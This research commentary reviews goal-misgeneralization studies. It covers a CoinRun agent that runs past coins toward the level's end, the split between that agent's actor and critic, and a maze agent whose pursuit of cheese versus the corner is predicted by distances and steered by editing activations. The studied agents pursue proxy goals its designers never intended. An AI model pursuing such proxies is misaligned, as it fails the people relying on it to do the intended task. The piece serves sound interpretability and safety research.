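So a coin can have a positive value attribution even if the policy ignores coins. Nor does a value function's response to the wall show that the policy responds to it. Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, posted a draft summary under jbkjr and Langosco's post which said the interpretability tools had found that both the policy and the value function responded much more to the right wall than to the coin. But the post describes attribution only for the value function. Its evidence about the policy is that the agent ran past the coins, which is good evidence that the policy wasn't pursuing them but no evidence that it responds to the wall. The distinction matters because when Langosco and colleagues made the end wall passable,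 the policy's behavior no longer matched the value function's estimates.

Researchers could attribute the actor's outputs directly. Hilton and colleagues point out that their method works for any output of the network, and *Decision Transformer Interpretability* describes a one-step version of it for the action scores of another kind of agent. Softmax probabilities depend only on the differences between scores, so it would make sense to attribute a difference, such as the score for "left" minus the score for "right" when a coin the agent has just passed is on its left. If the coin contributed nothing to that difference, that would be much better evidence that the agent doesn't value coins than any map of the critic.

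### Hilton's comments on the re-analysis

Jacob Hilton, the lead author of the 2020 article, replied under the 2021 post. He accepted its main conclusion, writing that the agent is without doubt best described as trying to reach the end of the level rather than the coin. But his objections to the attribution results are strong enough that the disappearance of the coin's attribution should count as a preliminary finding.

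Hilton pointed out that the published network had trained on the original version of CoinRun, while the moved-coin levels came from the Procgen version, which lacks the speed squares. The network therefore faced two changes at once, the moved coin and the missing squares. The missing squares could matter for the coin feature in particular, because it also responds to them. They are less of a concern for the behaviour, because Koch and colleagues' own agent had trained on the Procgen version and also ran past coins. As a control, Hilton suggested repeating the analysis with a network trained on the Procgen version, whose weights he and his colleagues had also published.

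Another problem is that jbkjr and Langosco used the altered levels both to select the features and to compute the attributions. Factorization keeps only the features that account for most of the attribution, so a coin feature whose attribution had only weakened might be left out and seem to have disappeared. Hilton proposed selecting the features on ordinary levels, then measuring the coin feature's attribution on the altered ones.

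If the attribution did turn out to be lower, Hilton wanted to know which part of the network was responsible. In integrated gradients, each attribution is an activation multiplied by an average slope. A lower activation would mean that the layers below detect the coin less strongly in its new place, while a lower slope would mean that the layers above respond less to that activation. He guessed that the cause was probably a mixture of both.

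In other networks, what activates a feature can differ from what the feature does to the output. Liu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *From Input to Output*, compared what activates each feature inside language models with how changing it affects the output. Among features with reliable descriptions of both, the two descriptions did not match in 70.7% of cases.

Hilton's remaining point weakens the evidence that the coin feature had split into several features tied to particular contexts. The pictures used to label a feature are its most extreme examples, which exaggerate small effects. Suppose a feature responds with 1.0 to coloured ground and with 1.1 to coloured ground with a coin on it. Nearly all of its strongest examples will then contain coins, although the coin accounts for less than a tenth of the response. Hilton had seen this in his own results, where one feature's examples all contained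 buzzsaws but the feature often responded to platforms without them.

None of these checks seems to have been published. Nobody answered Hilton in the thread, and the pixel maps in the 2022 paper do not address his questions because they use a different network and method. Attribution work on CoinRun has continued, but *Interpretable Learning Dynamics in Unsupervised Reinforcement Learning* (2025), for example, trained five new agents and did not return to the 2020 network. The checks would take little work, since the weights are public and most of the checks need no training. Until someone runs them, it remains unknown whether a misplaced coin fails to activate the coin feature or activates it without affecting the critic's estimate.

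## Is the CoinRun agent heading for the wall or just moving right?

Researchers can test whether the critic responds to the coin by comparing its estimates for images with and without a coin, which doesn't require attribution. Langosco and colleagues did this in 2022. They also made the end wall passable to see whether the agent would stop there.

"Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning" examines which part of the network makes the agent run past coins. The critic might have learned to value the wrong thing, with the actor following it, or the critic might value the coin correctly while the actor fails to follow the critic. The paper concludes that both parts generalise badly, in different ways.

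### The critic's estimate with and without a coin

Langosco and colleagues compared the critic's average estimate over 950 images from the beginning, middle and end of levels and from beyond the end, with and without a visible coin. The estimate was much higher at the end than anywhere else, and the coin made no discernible difference at any stage.

In an ordinary level, the correct value rises towards the end, so the estimate should rise too. But the estimate also stays high when there is no coin at the end, which is a mistake. An agent that has run past the coin and will not turn back will earn no reward, so the correct value is zero.

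A small effect is still possible despite "no discernible difference". If the 950 images were divided evenly among the eight groups, each group had about 119, and a difference between two groups would need to be about a quarter of the standard deviation within a group to be statistically significant. An effect as small as that of the coin-like background shape in Hilton and colleagues' network could easily go undetected, especially if the images with and without a coin also differed in other ways. The paper does not say whether they did.

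The comparison is still much better evidence than the plot of a single episode in the 2021 post about moved coins. The 950 images largely establish that the estimate is generally higher at the end of a level. They are less informative about the coin, because averaging over a whole stage can hide a brief rise that a plot of single steps would show.

### Making the end wall passable

Armstrong and colleagues saw an agent jumping against the solid end wall forever. It may have stayed there because it was seeking the wall and had reached it, or because it was just moving right and couldn't get any further.

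Langosco and colleagues therefore let the character pass through the wall. The agent reached the wall in 114 episodes, and each time it went through and kept moving right, so the true rate of stopping or turning back is probably below about 2.6% (the upper 95% confidence limit). They do not say in the paper how they edited the wall or whether it looked different afterwards.

They also plotted the critic's estimate over a typical episode of this kind. The estimate peaked around step 35, when the character was just to the left of the wall, about where the coin is in training. The agent went on through the wall even though the estimate was lower on the other side. The averages over the 950 images were also lower beyond the end of the level than at the end.

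The argument from these results has four steps:

1. The actor usually runs past coins, so "go to the coin" describes it badly.
2. The actor also leaves the wall behind, so "go to the wall" fails too, while "move right" fits both tests.
3. The critic's estimate is highest beside the wall, falls beyond it and barely depends on the coin. This fits "be at the wall" and doesn't fit "move right" or "go to the coin".
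4. The actor therefore does not do what the critic's estimates favour, even though the critic guided its training.

Langosco and colleagues call what the actor learned a "non-robust proxy of a non-robust proxy". The critic's estimate tracks the wall, which is a proxy for the coin, and the actor moves right, which is a proxy for heading to the wall.

The 2021 post suggested that the actor and critic both favoured a single "proxy objective" over the coin. That was a reasonable reading at the time because, with a solid wall, heading for the wall and moving right predicted the same behaviour. The post did mention that the actor and critic could in theory diverge.

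Inferring an agent's goal from its critic can therefore be misleading. Here, it would have pointed to the wall as the goal, and the prediction that the agent would stop there would have been wrong every time. The paper adds that such differences could cause goal misgeneralization even if the critic had learned the true value function.

### Why the actor and critic might learn different proxies

Langosco and colleagues attribute the disagreement to different inductive biases, or tendencies to learn some solutions over others that fit the training data equally well. But the actor and critic also had different tasks. The critic can predict reward from the end wall as well as from the coin, while the actor needs neither cue because moving right is nearly always the best action near the end of a level.

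In *Studying the Interplay Between the Actor and Critic Representations in Reinforcement Learning*, Garcin, McInroe and colleagues (2025) make a similar argument with an imaginary assembly line, where an agent accepts or rejects parts. An ideal actor could reduce everything it sees to two internal states, "accept" and "reject". The critic needs to distinguish more states, because future reward also depends on what else is on the line. When they trained agents on Procgen with separate networks for the actor and critic, the actor's network retained less information than the critic's about which level the agent was in.

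In the CoinRun agent of Koch and colleagues, by contrast, the actor and critic share most of their network. The critic's estimate responds to the end of the level, so some information about the end must reach the last layer they share. It is therefore unlikely that the actor fails to stop at the wall because it can't detect it. More likely, the actor's own layers make little use of that information, or use it only to keep pressing "right".

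### Should the actor have stopped at the wall?

According to Langosco and colleagues, an actor that generalised consistently with the critic would stay at the wall, or return to it after passing through. The formula behind PPO shows in what sense this is true. PPO adjusts the probability of each action according to the action's advantage, which for a single step is

*A* = *r* + 0.999 × *V*(next image) − *V*(current image)

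where *r* is the reward on that step and *V* is the critic's estimate. (PPO combines such terms over many steps.)

In an ordinary level with the coin five steps away, a perfect critic's estimate is 10 × 0.999⁵ = 9.95. A step to the right raises the estimate to 9.96, so the step's advantage is 0.999 × 9.96 − 9.95 = 0, meaning the result was as good as expected. Standing still has an advantage of 0.999 × 9.95 − 9.95, or about −0.01, so training slightly discourages the agent from waiting near the wall.

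Now suppose that the wall is passable, there is no coin, and the critic's estimate is 9.95 beside the wall and 7 beyond it (the 7 is made up for the example). The advantage of standing still is again −0.01, but the advantage of going through is 0.999 × 7 − 9.95, or about −2.96. Staying is much better by the critic's estimates, so Langosco and colleagues are right that the two parts disagree.

But PPO uses the critic's estimates only during training, and training contained no passable walls. In the situations that did occur, going right was consistent with those estimates. Training never required the actor and critic to agree about passable walls, so their disagreement there doesn't mean that the actor failed to learn from the critic.

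Describing the critic as having a "move to the wall" objective is also misleading, because the critic predicts reward. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2025) distinguishes a state's reward from its value, which is the reward expected from there on. In its example, an agent must pass through a middle state that carries a penalty to reach a large reward. The middle state has a high value because of the reward that follows. An agent that treats this value as a reward stays in the middle state and incurs the penalty forever.

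The end wall had a similar role in CoinRun training. Being next to it earned no reward, but a coin was always close by. The critic's peak at the wall is consistent with it having learned that seeing the wall comes shortly before a reward. That prediction is wrong when the coin is elsewhere, but the error doesn't show that any part of the network treats the wall as a goal in itself.

### A passable wall is also unfamiliar

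Touching the coin ends the episode, so the agent never had to stop at the end of a level in training. Its actor could have learned to use the wall as a cue to run towards without learning to stop there. The test is therefore strong evidence against a policy of reaching the wall and staying, but weaker evidence that the wall doesn't influence the agent's approach.

The view from beyond the wall was also new to the network. The agent has no memory, so once the wall is out of view, it has no information that there was a wall to return to. Its movement to the right may then be little more than the network's default response to an unfamiliar image. The consistency of the 114 episodes doesn't rule this out, because a network can respond to unfamiliar images in the same way every time.

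A test with less novelty would place a copy of the end wall halfway along a level, with an open path over it. The researcher could then compare how likely the actor is to press "right" near this copy and near an ordinary obstacle of the same height. Equal probabilities would be better evidence that the wall itself doesn't attract the actor.

"Move right" also needs a qualification. An agent that pressed "right" regardless of danger would die often, and the trained agent jumps and dodges. Armstrong and colleagues describe a level in which their standard agent stayed on the left and did not approach the monsters, while their ACE agent jumped straight to the coin. The hypothesis that fits is closer to "move right when it is safe". (Whether such a tendency counts as a goal at all is a separate matter.)

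### Separating a direction from a destination

The agent's passing through the wall is evidence that it isn't heading for the usual end of the level. But an agent heading for the furthest point it can reach would also go through the wall if the level continues beyond it. "Move right" and "reach the far end" still predict the same behaviour, because the far end has been on the right in every level so far.

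A mirrored level would test whether the agent is heading for the wall or just moving right. The character would start on the right, with the obstacles, the coin and the end wall all to its left. The table compares the three edits.

| The agent pursues | Coin moved, wall solid | End wall passable | Level mirrored |
|---|---|---|---|
| the coin | Goes to the coin | Goes to the coin | Crosses the level to the left |
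| the end wall | Stops at the wall | Stays at the wall or returns to it | Crosses the level to the left |
| the far end | Stops at the wall | Goes through if the level continues | Crosses the level to the left |
| moving right | Gets stuck at the wall | Goes through and continues | Gets stuck near the start |
| *Observed* | *Usually passes the coin and runs to the wall* | *Went through in 114 of 114 episodes* | *No reported test* |

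A researcher could run this test without a new level generator by using the ordinary game, flipping each image left to right before the network receives it, and swapping the left and right buttons in the network's outputs. For the network, this is the same as playing a mirrored level with normal controls if the game's physics are symmetrical.

If the agent crossed the level to the left, it could not have been simply moving right. Getting stuck near the start would be less informative, because the agent might have been moving right or might have been unable to play in a direction it had never practised, which would be a capability failure. Another difficulty is that the agent can head for a far end it cannot see only if something in view indicates which way the level runs. In the middle of an ordinary level, it may have only its habit of going right to guide it, and there the two hypotheses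 could describe the same computation.

Nobody appears to have reported a mirrored CoinRun test. The closest published work seems to be *Task-Induced Representational Invariances Depend on Learning Objective in Deep RL* (2026), which tests mirror images in two other games, Pong and CartPole (balancing a pole on a moving cart). In CartPole, the researchers took 500 random states, reversed the positions and velocities, and measured how similar the network's activations were for each state and its mirror image. This shows whether a network represents mirrored states similarly, but not which way an agent would go in a mirrored level.

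Even a clear result from a mirrored level would cover only one edit, and a description of the agent that fits one edit may fail on another. Brown and Young had each of their maze agents choose between two objects in all 276 pairings of 24 objects. They fitted a score for each object using three quarters of the pairings, then used the scores to predict which object the agent would choose more often in the rest. The predictions were right 89.73% of the time. A comparable test for CoinRun would use many edited levels and check whether "move right when it is safe" predicts the agent's behaviour in levels not used to form that description.

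## When does the maze agent choose the cheese over the corner?

Langosco and colleagues trained a maze agent with the cheese fixed in the corner square, and it goes to the corner wherever the cheese is. Mini and colleagues studied an agent trained with the cheese anywhere in the top-right 5 by 5 squares, and its behaviour varies from maze to maze. In one maze it makes a four-square detour from the path to the corner to get the cheese, but in another it won't make a two-square detour. Neither "it pursues the cheese" nor "it pursues the corner" fits both mazes, so the researchers looked for features of a maze that predict what the agent will do.

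### Why this agent is less consistent

When the cheese could be anywhere in a 5 by 5 region, a mouse that went to the exact corner and stayed there would often miss it, so training must have rewarded some moves for bringing the mouse closer to the cheese.

Those moves came in a narrow range of situations. Peli Grietzer (2023), who ran the project's statistics and describes them in *Behavioural statistics for a maze-solving agent*, thinks that in nearly every training maze the path to the cheese left the path to the corner inside the 5 by 5 region, though the team had not formally checked this. The cheese was then close to the mouse and close to the corner at the same time. Test mazes can separate these two kinds of closeness, and nothing in training determined what the network should do about cheese that is near the mouse but far from the corner. (Heading for the cheese from anywhere would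 also have earned the full reward, so training didn't force the agent to be inconsistent.)

### Which runs count

The researchers drew 10,000 mazes at random, with the cheese anywhere, and ran the agent once in each. They then discarded two kinds of maze:

- mazes with the cheese on the way to the corner, since the mouse has nothing to decide there
- mazes with the cheese inside the 5 by 5 region, which resemble training and where the cheese is probably only a few steps from the decision square anyway

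This left 5,239 runs, each in a maze with a decision square, where the paths to the cheese and the corner part.

The mouse reached the cheese in 71.4% of these runs. It had to leave the path to the corner each time, so few of these successes can be accidents, and the cheese clearly attracts this agent. But the mouse failed to get the cheese in the other 28.6% of runs, which is far too often for an agent that simply pursues cheese and had collected it in nearly every training episode.

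In some mazes the mouse settles well below the corner without reaching the cheese. The statistics therefore measure how often it reaches the cheese, and only roughly how often it chooses the cheese over the corner.

### Three distances

In the small maze below, # is a wall, M is the mouse's starting square, D is the decision square, C is the cheese and T is the top-right corner. (A real maze of this size would have more dead ends.)

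```
. . C # # # # # T
. # # # # # # # .
. . . # # # . . .
# # . # # # . # #
. . D . . . . # #
. # # # # # # # #
. # # # # # # # #
. # # # # # # # #
M # # # # # # # #
```

Three distances turned out to be useful for predicting whether the mouse gets the cheese:

- The walking distance from the decision square to the cheese. Here it is 8 steps: two up, two left, two up and two right.
- The straight-line distance from the decision square to the cheese. Here it is 4 squares, because the line ignores the wall below the cheese.
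- The straight-line distance from the cheese to the top-right corner, which is 6 squares here.

Only walking distance should matter to an agent that plans its route well, and it should matter very little. With the training discount of 0.999 per step, cheese 8 steps away is worth 9.92 and cheese 4 steps away is worth 9.96. Straight-line distance doesn't change the length of the walk or the reward, but it could still affect a convolutional network, whose filters combine nearby parts of the image even when a wall separates them.

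### Predicting the choice

Logistic regression turns a weighted sum of features into a probability. Let *w* be the walking distance to the cheese, *s* the straight-line distance to it and *c* the cheese's distance from the corner. The fitted model is

P(cheese) = 1 / (1 + e^(−*z*)), where *z* = 1.355 − 0.577*w* − 0.516*s* − 1.405*c*

All three weights on the distances are negative, so the mouse is less likely to get the cheese when any of these distances is larger. The numbers make sense only if the researchers first rescaled the distances, probably to standard deviations from the average. If so, the model predicts a 79% chance that the mouse gets the cheese in a maze with average distances. Moving the cheese one standard deviation further from the corner lowers the chance to 49%, while lengthening the walk by one standard deviation lowers it to 69%. Grietzer warns against relying on the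 sizes of the weights and puts more trust in their signs.

The table gives the accuracy of the regression with different sets of distances, tested on runs that the researchers had not used for fitting.

| Distances used | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None (always guess "cheese") | 71.4% |
| Cheese to corner | 77.3% |
| Walking and straight-line distance to the cheese | 75.9% |
| Cheese to corner, walking distance to the cheese | 81.7% |
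| Cheese to corner, straight-line distance to the cheese | 81.9% |
| All three | 82.4% |

Using all three distances reduces the share of wrong predictions from 28.6% to 17.6%. This is good evidence for the mixture hypothesis, that the agent's target depends on the maze. If the agent had chosen between cheese and corner at random, with the same odds in every maze, using features of the maze would not have improved on the constant guess.

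No model of this kind could reach 100%, because the agent draws its actions at random and might behave differently on a second run of the same maze. Brown and Young avoided most of this noise by predicting choices over 100 mazes, but their scores for objects do not depend on where the object lies. Such scores would model the 5 by 5 agent poorly, because whether the cheese attracts that agent depends on where the cheese is.

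### Separating distances that go together

The researchers started with eleven features. Ten were the walking and straight-line distances between five pairs of landmarks, and the last was the cheese's distance from the bottom-left corner of the game's grid. Six features beat the constant guess when used alone, and all six measured the cheese's distance from either the decision square or the top right. The distance between the decision square and the top right did not help on its own.

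These six distances are correlated with one another. For example, the walking and straight-line distances to the cheese have a correlation of 0.886. Dan Braun had warned in a comment on the project's first post that when variables are correlated, even the sign of a weight may be misleading, as it can be for the coin and the end wall in CoinRun.

A standard measure of the problem is the variance inflation factor, 1/(1 − *R*²), where *R*² is the share of a feature's variation that the other features predict. A value above 4 is a common warning sign. Of the six distances, the straight-line distances from the cheese to the corner square and to the 5 by 5 region had factors of about 108, which makes their weights about ten times as uncertain as they would be without the correlation. The factors for the final three distances were much lower, at 1.05 for the cheese's distance from the corner and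 about 4.65 for the other two.

The researchers chose the final three by checking which signs were stable. They fitted the six-distance regression 2,000 times, each time with a different random split of the runs into fitting and testing sets. The three distances in the model above kept their negative signs throughout, and the other three shrank to almost nothing or turned positive. (The paper prints one of the stable weights as +0.523. The post has −0.523, which must be right if the sign never flipped.)

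They also tried 200 random subsets of the features. According to the paper, the coefficients of the three distances never changed sign here either, but Grietzer's post mentions "a few sign flips" for the cheese's distance from the corner. A few flips would not be surprising, since some subsets must have contained both that distance and the nearly identical distance to the 5 by 5 region.

This procedure is reasonable but informal, as the researchers say. The three distances also predict less well than all six together, which reach 84.1%. Adding almost any fourth distance to the three improves the predictions, but the added distance often has the opposite sign from the one it has on its own, and Grietzer declines to interpret these additions.

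### Changing only the length of the walk

Editing the maze is a better way to separate walking distance from straight-line distance. In the maze drawn above, suppose an experimenter opens the wall square just below the cheese and blocks the leftmost square of that row. The walk from the decision square to the cheese falls from 8 steps to 4, while the cheese, the decision square and the corner stay where they are.

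The researchers made pairs of mazes on this principle and found that lengthening the walk reliably made the mouse less likely to go for the cheese. They measured how likely the mouse was to step towards the cheese at the decision square, not whether it reached the cheese. A mouse that acts partly at random has more chances to go astray on a longer walk. If it had a 2% chance of giving up at each step, it would complete 92% of 4-step walks but only 85% of 8-step walks, even if it was pursuing the same thing in both. Measuring only the first step in the edited mazes rules out this explanation. However, Grietzer doesn't say how many mazes the team edited, and describes their experience with them as extensive but not rigorous.

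### Does straight-line distance matter?

The evidence that straight-line distance to the cheese influences the agent's choice is weak, although the project's first post presented this as one of its main findings and the team had predicted it. Leaving this distance out of the three-distance model lowers accuracy by 0.7 percentage points, or about 37 runs out of 5,239. When the researchers repeated the analysis on a second batch of 10,000 runs, their other results replicated, but leaving this distance out did not lower accuracy.

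Leaving out the walking distance lowers accuracy even less, by 0.5 points, but the edited mazes are separate evidence that it matters. Leaving out both distances lowers accuracy by 5.1 points. So the cheese's closeness to the mouse certainly helps to predict the choice, but we can't tell from the regression which kind of closeness is responsible.

Editing mazes has not settled the question either. Grietzer reports that edits to the straight-line distance were harder to make and gave mixed results. The experimenter has to move the cheese or the decision square without changing the length of the walk or the cheese's distance from the corner. Grietzer now believes only weakly in the effect, and Alex Turner, who supervised the project, in hindsight would not have made it a headline result.

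### Networks trained on other regions

The researchers also fitted the three-distance model to other networks in the series, trained with cheese in regions from 3 by 3 to 15 by 15, using about 550 mazes for each network. The networks trained with cheese in the 1 by 1 and 2 by 2 regions never went for cheese outside the top-right 5 by 5 squares, so there was no choice to model.

| Distance | Weight in the 13 networks |
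|---|---|
| Cheese to corner | Negative in all 13 |
| Walking distance to the cheese | Negative in all 13 |
| Straight-line distance to the cheese | Negative in 9, zero in 3, positive in 1 |

Walking distance to the cheese and the cheese's distance from the corner therefore influence the agent's choice in more than one training run. The effect of straight-line distance to the cheese is again less consistent. Its largest negative weight, −0.745, is in the 5 by 5 network, which the researchers happened to study most closely.

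A commenter under Grietzer's post thought the whole pattern might be fragile, and predicted that training with cheese in two separate corners would produce a mouse that nearly always finds it. One of the researchers replied that networks retrained with the same design had behaved similarly, and that even the 15 by 15 network sometimes passes up the cheese. (How often each network succeeds is a matter of what its training varied.)

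### Is the effect of the corner an artefact?

The cheese's distance from the corner is the most useful of the three predictors and the hardest to explain. In the comments on the post by Mini and colleagues, a reader named Vivek asked why this distance matters so much, since a convolutional layer applies the same filters everywhere in the image. Another reader guessed that the real relationships were nonlinear. In a regression that can only add up weighted distances, the weight on this distance might then compensate for a poor fit to the others.

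One of the researchers was confident that the effect was real and pointed to the mazes with the four-square and two-square detours. The cheese the mouse collected was further from its path, in both walking and straight-line distance, but nearer the corner. The reader then withdrew the guess because they had been thinking of a different distance.

monte m (the username of Monte MacDiarmid, another member of the team) followed up with heat maps of 10,000 runs, showing how often the mouse found cheese at each position relative to the corner. Success was perfect inside the training region and fell off clearly with distance from it, though not in a straight line. Even the smallest group of positions contained 35 runs. Since a heat map assumes nothing about the shape of the relationship, this largely answers the worry that the regression had invented the effect.

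MacDiarmid acknowledged that this doesn't show that distance from the corner is the cause. Another possible cause is maze size, which was not among the eleven features, since only large mazes can have cheese far from the corner. An experimenter could check this by comparing mazes of the same size, or by moving the cheese within a single maze while keeping the detour length fixed.

Part of the answer to Vivek's puzzle about filters is that the network's last layers are not convolutional and can give each position in the image its own weight. The agent's tendency to go to the top right at all requires some sensitivity to position.

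The effect of the straight-line distance from the decision square to the 5 by 5 region is more doubtful. This was one of four distances in the first post's regression, and its weight was positive, so a mouse further from the region seemed more likely to get the cheese. The researchers had expected the opposite, and had found the opposite when they looked at this distance alone. They suspected an artefact, and Grietzer's fuller analysis supported this.

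A later commenter suggested that the further away the corner is, the less effort the cheese takes by comparison. The positive weight could also mean that the mouse more readily takes cheese that lies in the direction of the corner. If the distances from the decision square to the cheese and from the cheese to the corner both stay fixed, the decision square can be further from the corner only if the cheese lies more nearly between the two. The regression is consistent with both explanations, and also with the weight meaning nothing.

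### What one square per maze leaves open

Even the well-supported effects fit more than one account of the agent. Grietzer favours an account with two separate influences, one towards the cheese and one towards the top right, whose strengths vary with the situation. But he also sketches a single fixed goal that might produce the same two strong effects. The agent would value every step it spends near the corner, place a fixed value on the cheese and discount the future. If it also didn't know that the cheese ends the episode, it would prefer cheese that is a short walk away and close to the corner. Grietzer doubts that this model would predict individual runs well, but thinks it should be tested fairly.

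Data from the decision square alone also cannot show whether the agent's priorities change as it moves through a maze. To find out, a researcher has to put the mouse at every square and look at the network's action probabilities. *Exploring Shard-like Behavior* (2024) did this for the same network in mazes without walls. The cheese strongly changed the mouse's moves when it was nearby and hardly at all when it was far away. The post takes this as evidence that straight-line distance influences the agent. But in a maze without walls, the walking distance is never more than about 1.4 times the straight-line distance, so the test can't separate the effects of the two.

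When the same mazes contained no cheese, the network clearly preferred the top right only if the mouse was near an edge or another corner. In the middle of the empty space, its moves had no consistent direction. This casts some doubt on the idea that the agent pursues the corner. But training never included a maze without walls, so the agent may have lacked competence in an unfamiliar setting, and the result may not show what it pursues in ordinary mazes.

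## Where does the maze network hold the cheese's location, and does that steer it?

The mouse's choice at the decision square depends partly on where the cheese is, so the network must carry the cheese's position from the image to the action probabilities. Mini and colleagues looked for this information in a network trained with cheese in the top-right 5 by 5 squares. They examined a layer about halfway through, which has 128 channels of 16 by 16 activations, and found eleven channels that seem to mark the cheese's position on a small map of the maze. By editing these channels, they could often send the mouse to a place they chose, though not to every place.

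### Eleven channels chosen by eye

Peli Grietzer found channel 55 while looking through the channels that changed most when the team removed the cheese from a maze (the same comparison gave them the cheese vector). Channel 55 has positive activations of around 0.6 at the cheese and mostly negative ones, around −0.2, elsewhere. When the team moved the cheese to the left in a maze editor that updated the activations with each change, the positive patch moved left too.

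Grietzer then set the whole channel to zero and compared the mouse's behaviour in dozens of mazes. The cheese attracted the mouse slightly but reliably less, and nothing else seemed to change.

The researchers inspected all 128 channels and found ten more that follow the cheese in the same way: 7, 8, 42, 44, 77, 82, 88, 89, 99 and 113. They moved the cheese and judged the resulting pictures by eye, without a numerical threshold. This method works well for obvious cases but can miss a channel that carries the position less visibly, for instance as a small change on top of a strong response to walls.

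Trim and Grayston (2024), in *Mechanistic Interpretability of Reinforcement Learning Agents*, viewed activations in earlier layers of a maze network from the same series. In the first layer they saw channels for walls, paths and corners. In a layer from the next block they saw several that responded near the mouse, but none that picked out the cheese alone. They suggest that the network might ignore the cheese as a result of goal misgeneralization, or that it might need the wider context of deeper layers to single out the cheese. The second explanation fits better. The first can't be right for a network with a channel like 55 further on, because later layers receive the image only through earlier ones. If channel 55 follows the cheese, the layers before it must pass on the cheese's position in some form, even if it isn't visible in any single channel.

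A map-like channel can also represent something other than where objects are. *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (2026) describes a network that plays Sokoban, a puzzle game about pushing boxes onto targets. Some of its channels hold a plan, in which a high activation at a position means that the agent will push a box there in a particular direction. So if an image of channel 55 shows a bright patch on the cheese, it suggests what the channel contributes to the mouse's behaviour, but a test has to confirm it.

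Mini and colleagues proposed a testable hypothesis that the eleven channels' effect on the mouse's actions depends only on the cheese's position in the image. If this is right, changing the walls or the mouse's position while the cheese stays in place would not change what these channels contribute. The hypothesis doesn't restrict the other 117 channels, which could depend on anything, including the cheese.

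### Swapping in activations from another maze

The test comes from *Causal Scrubbing* (2022), a method that the AI safety organisation Redwood Research developed for checking explanations of neural networks. Suppose the explanation is that a group of activations matters only because it carries a certain fact about the input. The researcher replaces those activations with ones from another input that shares the fact, and checks whether the network's behaviour stays the same, as it should if the explanation is correct.

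Resampled activations are ones the network computes for a different input, so they keep the usual range and variety and lose only their connection to the current maze. Setting the activations to zero or to their average would be simpler, but a layer that never receives all zeros in normal operation may respond to them in ways unrelated to the missing information.

For the cheese-tracking channels, the procedure is as follows:

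1. Take a maze, A, and generate an unrelated maze, B, with its cheese at the same position in the image.
2. Run the network on B and store the activations of the eleven channels.
3. Run the network on A as far as the middle layer, and overwrite the eleven channels with the stored activations.
4. Let the remaining layers finish, and compare the action probabilities with the original ones.
5. Repeat with a maze whose cheese is somewhere else.

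If the hypothesis is right, the mouse in maze A should behave as before when maze B has its cheese in the same place. When B's cheese is elsewhere, the mouse should act more as if its own cheese were there, at least if these channels carry much of the information about the cheese's location.

Mini and colleagues ran this comparison on 200 mazes and recorded whether the most probable action at the decision square changed. It changed in 40% of the mazes (about 80) when the activations came from a maze with the cheese elsewhere, and in 11% (22) when the cheese was in the same place. That gap is too large to be luck, so the position of the cheese in the other maze affects what the mouse does in this one, and it can only do so through the eleven channels.

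The 11% is too high for the hypothesis to be exactly true. These channels also carry information other than the cheese's position, and it sometimes changes the network's choice. Nearby walls are a likely source. At this depth, changing one pixel in the middle of the image can affect about 100 of a channel's 256 activations, so each activation depends on a wide patch of the image. An activation at the cheese will therefore reflect some of the maze around it.

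The 40% seems rather low. The unmodified agent gets the cheese in roughly 70% of mazes with a decision square. If the eleven channels were its only source for the cheese's position, a wrong position should have turned the mouse towards the corner in most of those mazes. Some choices should stay the same because the false position may lie in the same direction as the real one, but the low figure is still some evidence that the network also gets the cheese's real position from somewhere else.

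### The weaker result over whole mazes

Mini and colleagues also measured the effect at every open square of 30 mazes. They calculated how much probability the swap moved between actions at each square, then took the average. As a control, they did the same with eleven channels chosen at random from the rest. Their first post on the project also compares channel 55 with one randomly chosen channel, number 52.

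| Channels replaced | Cheese in the same place | Cheese in a random place |
|---|---|---|
| The eleven cheese-tracking channels | 0.88% | 1.26% |
| Eleven other channels, chosen at random | 0.60% | 0.54% |
| Channel 55 alone | 0.18% | 0.31% |
| Channel 52 alone | 0.06% | 0.06% |

The cheese's location in the other maze matters for the cheese-tracking channels but not for the random ones, apart from a small difference in the wrong direction. This answers the concern that most channels in the layer might depend on the cheese and that the team had merely noticed eleven of them.

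But if the hypothesis were true, the 0.88% should be close to zero. Instead, it is 70% of the figure for cheese in a random place, and it is higher than the 0.60% for the random channels, about which the researchers had made no claim. Alex Turner thought these numbers were somewhat weaker than he would expect under the hypothesis.

The team suggests that they had probably selected channels that strongly influence the actions, so any disturbance to them, relevant or not, has a larger effect. The last two rows of the table fit this explanation, because replacing channel 55 has three times the effect of replacing channel 52 even when the cheese is in the same place. One random channel is weak evidence, though. The explanation also accounts only for why 0.88% is larger than 0.60%, not for why 0.88% isn't near zero.

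The average is also a poor measure of what the mouse will do. Suppose a maze has 100 open squares, and a swap moves 80 percentage points of probability from the cheese path to the corner path at the decision square but changes nothing else. The mouse will usually go to the corner instead of the cheese, yet the average change over the maze is only 0.8 percentage points. Many tiny changes in dead ends the mouse never enters could produce the same average. A reader of the first post raised this objection and suggested weighting each square by how often the mouse would visit it.

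The decision-square test avoids the problem by using only the square where the choice matters most, and it separates the two conditions much more clearly. Together, the results support a weaker hypothesis than the original. The eleven channels carry the cheese's position to the rest of the network, and the mouse's choices depend on it, but the channels also carry other information.

### Moving the target with one activation

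If the later layers read the cheese's position from these channels, a researcher should be able to write a false position into them. To test this, Mini and colleagues set one activation in channel 55 to +5.5 on every forward pass. They left the image and the layer's other 32,767 activations unchanged, and the rest of the network ran as usual.

The mouse often walked to the part of the maze that corresponded to the edited activation, and in some mazes it ignored the real cheese. The correspondence is approximate because the 16 by 16 grid of activations covers 25 by 25 game squares, which makes each activation about one and a half squares wide. The edit also failed fairly often. In some mazes the mouse's most probable route did not change, although the probabilities along it did.

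A large, arbitrary change to a network might simply be expected to break it. Here the same edit at different positions sent the mouse to different places, and it still found its way through the corridors to get there. General damage would not produce that. The result also tells against another way the network could have used the cheese. In training the cheese was always near the top right, so the network might have used it as a landmark for working out where the top right was. In that case, contradictory positions in different channels could have seriously upset the mouse's navigation. (Whether a channel like this holds a belief about the cheese or part of a motive to reach it is a separate question.)

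The eleven channels differ somewhat in how they affect the mouse. Editing channel 88 has nearly the same effect as editing channel 55, but channel 42 seems to influence the mouse only in certain parts of the maze, possibly including the top-right corner. One of the researchers described the channels as gates to slightly different computations, each of which makes the mouse more likely to go for the cheese under slightly different conditions. For some experiments the team used only seven of the channels, which they called the effective channels, leaving out 7, 42, 44 and 99.

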